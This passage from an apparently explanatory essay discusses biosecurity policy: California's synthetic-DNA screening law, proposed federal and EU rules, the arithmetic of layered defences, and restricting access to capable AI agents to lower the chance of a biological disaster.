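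A California law signed on 30 September goes further by requiring every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesisers in the state to screen, whoever pays for the research. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026) sets penalties of up to $5,000 a day. But the law ties screening to the federal framework of September 2024, which the White House replaced five weeks later. Unless the state legislature amends the law, companies in California will have to follow rules that the federal government has abandoned, and a fixed standard is a poor defence against offenders whose tools improve every few months.

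Congress could resolve this with a single national rule. Two bipartisan bills were pending in November, and NTI wants Congress to combine them into a law covering every supplier. In June, researchers, security experts and former White House officials had called for mandatory screening, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

The European Commission has proposed a European law partly because national rules on screening differ or don't exist. Health ministers first debated it in June, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) thinks American rules could spread screening abroad faster than diplomacy, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American laboratories. That seems likely for large suppliers, but a small company with only local customers would not have that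 reason to comply.

### Partial barriers or fewer holders?

Screening alone would not achieve a 98% reduction even if every supplier did it well, because, as Gronvall notes, there are other ways to produce a dangerous pathogen. Supporters of layered defence reply that no single barrier has to. Four independent barriers that each stopped 63% of attempts would together stop about 98%. Monrad and colleagues are extending their work to companies that do research for others, automated laboratories, and suppliers of live pathogens. They also want better ways to report signs of misuse to the police. A customer who is refused can try again elsewhere, but may be arrested before he succeeds if the supplier reports him.

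Some possible layers of defense are still weak. American border officers can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it, according to *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* (Atanda, 2026).

As with the measures against bank fraud, the calculation depends on the barriers failing independently. Suppose one attempt in 20 comes from someone who can get past all four, perhaps because he works in a well-equipped laboratory and has a good reason for everything he orders. The chance of a disaster in ten years would rise from about 9% to 29%. More barriers of the same kind would hardly reduce that chance, because such a person would get past them too.

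Stopping proliferation means keeping the capability itself from spreading. If only 10,000 vetted people had such an agent, instead of a million, the chance of a disaster would fall from 99% to about 5%, even with no other barriers. That assumes that the vetted people are no more dangerous than anyone else, and that nobody else can get an equivalent agent. The second assumption is weak because open-weight models have been catching up within months. Preventing that everywhere would require the kind of control over computers and software that makes Bostrom's remedy unattractive.

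Even a temporary restriction has some value. At the model's rate, keeping the agent from the million holders for six months would avoid a 22% chance of a disaster in that period. The same risk would begin when the restriction ended, unless defenders had used the delay to reduce it.

For most crimes, the case for layered defenses is stronger, because partial success is worth having and controlling every model would cost too much. For biological weapons, the tolerable number of successful attacks is close to zero, so it makes sense both to keep the most dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models for as long as possible and to make the materials harder to obtain. Screening matters more as the knowledge spreads, but Monrad and colleagues accept that advances in technology could make it less robust than they had hoped, and say they would then give it lower priority.

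Neither approach helps once an attack has succeeded. Gronvall regards screening as one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. These would reduce deaths from any outbreak, whatever its cause, so they would be worth paying for even if nobody in the apocalyptic residual ever attempted an attack.
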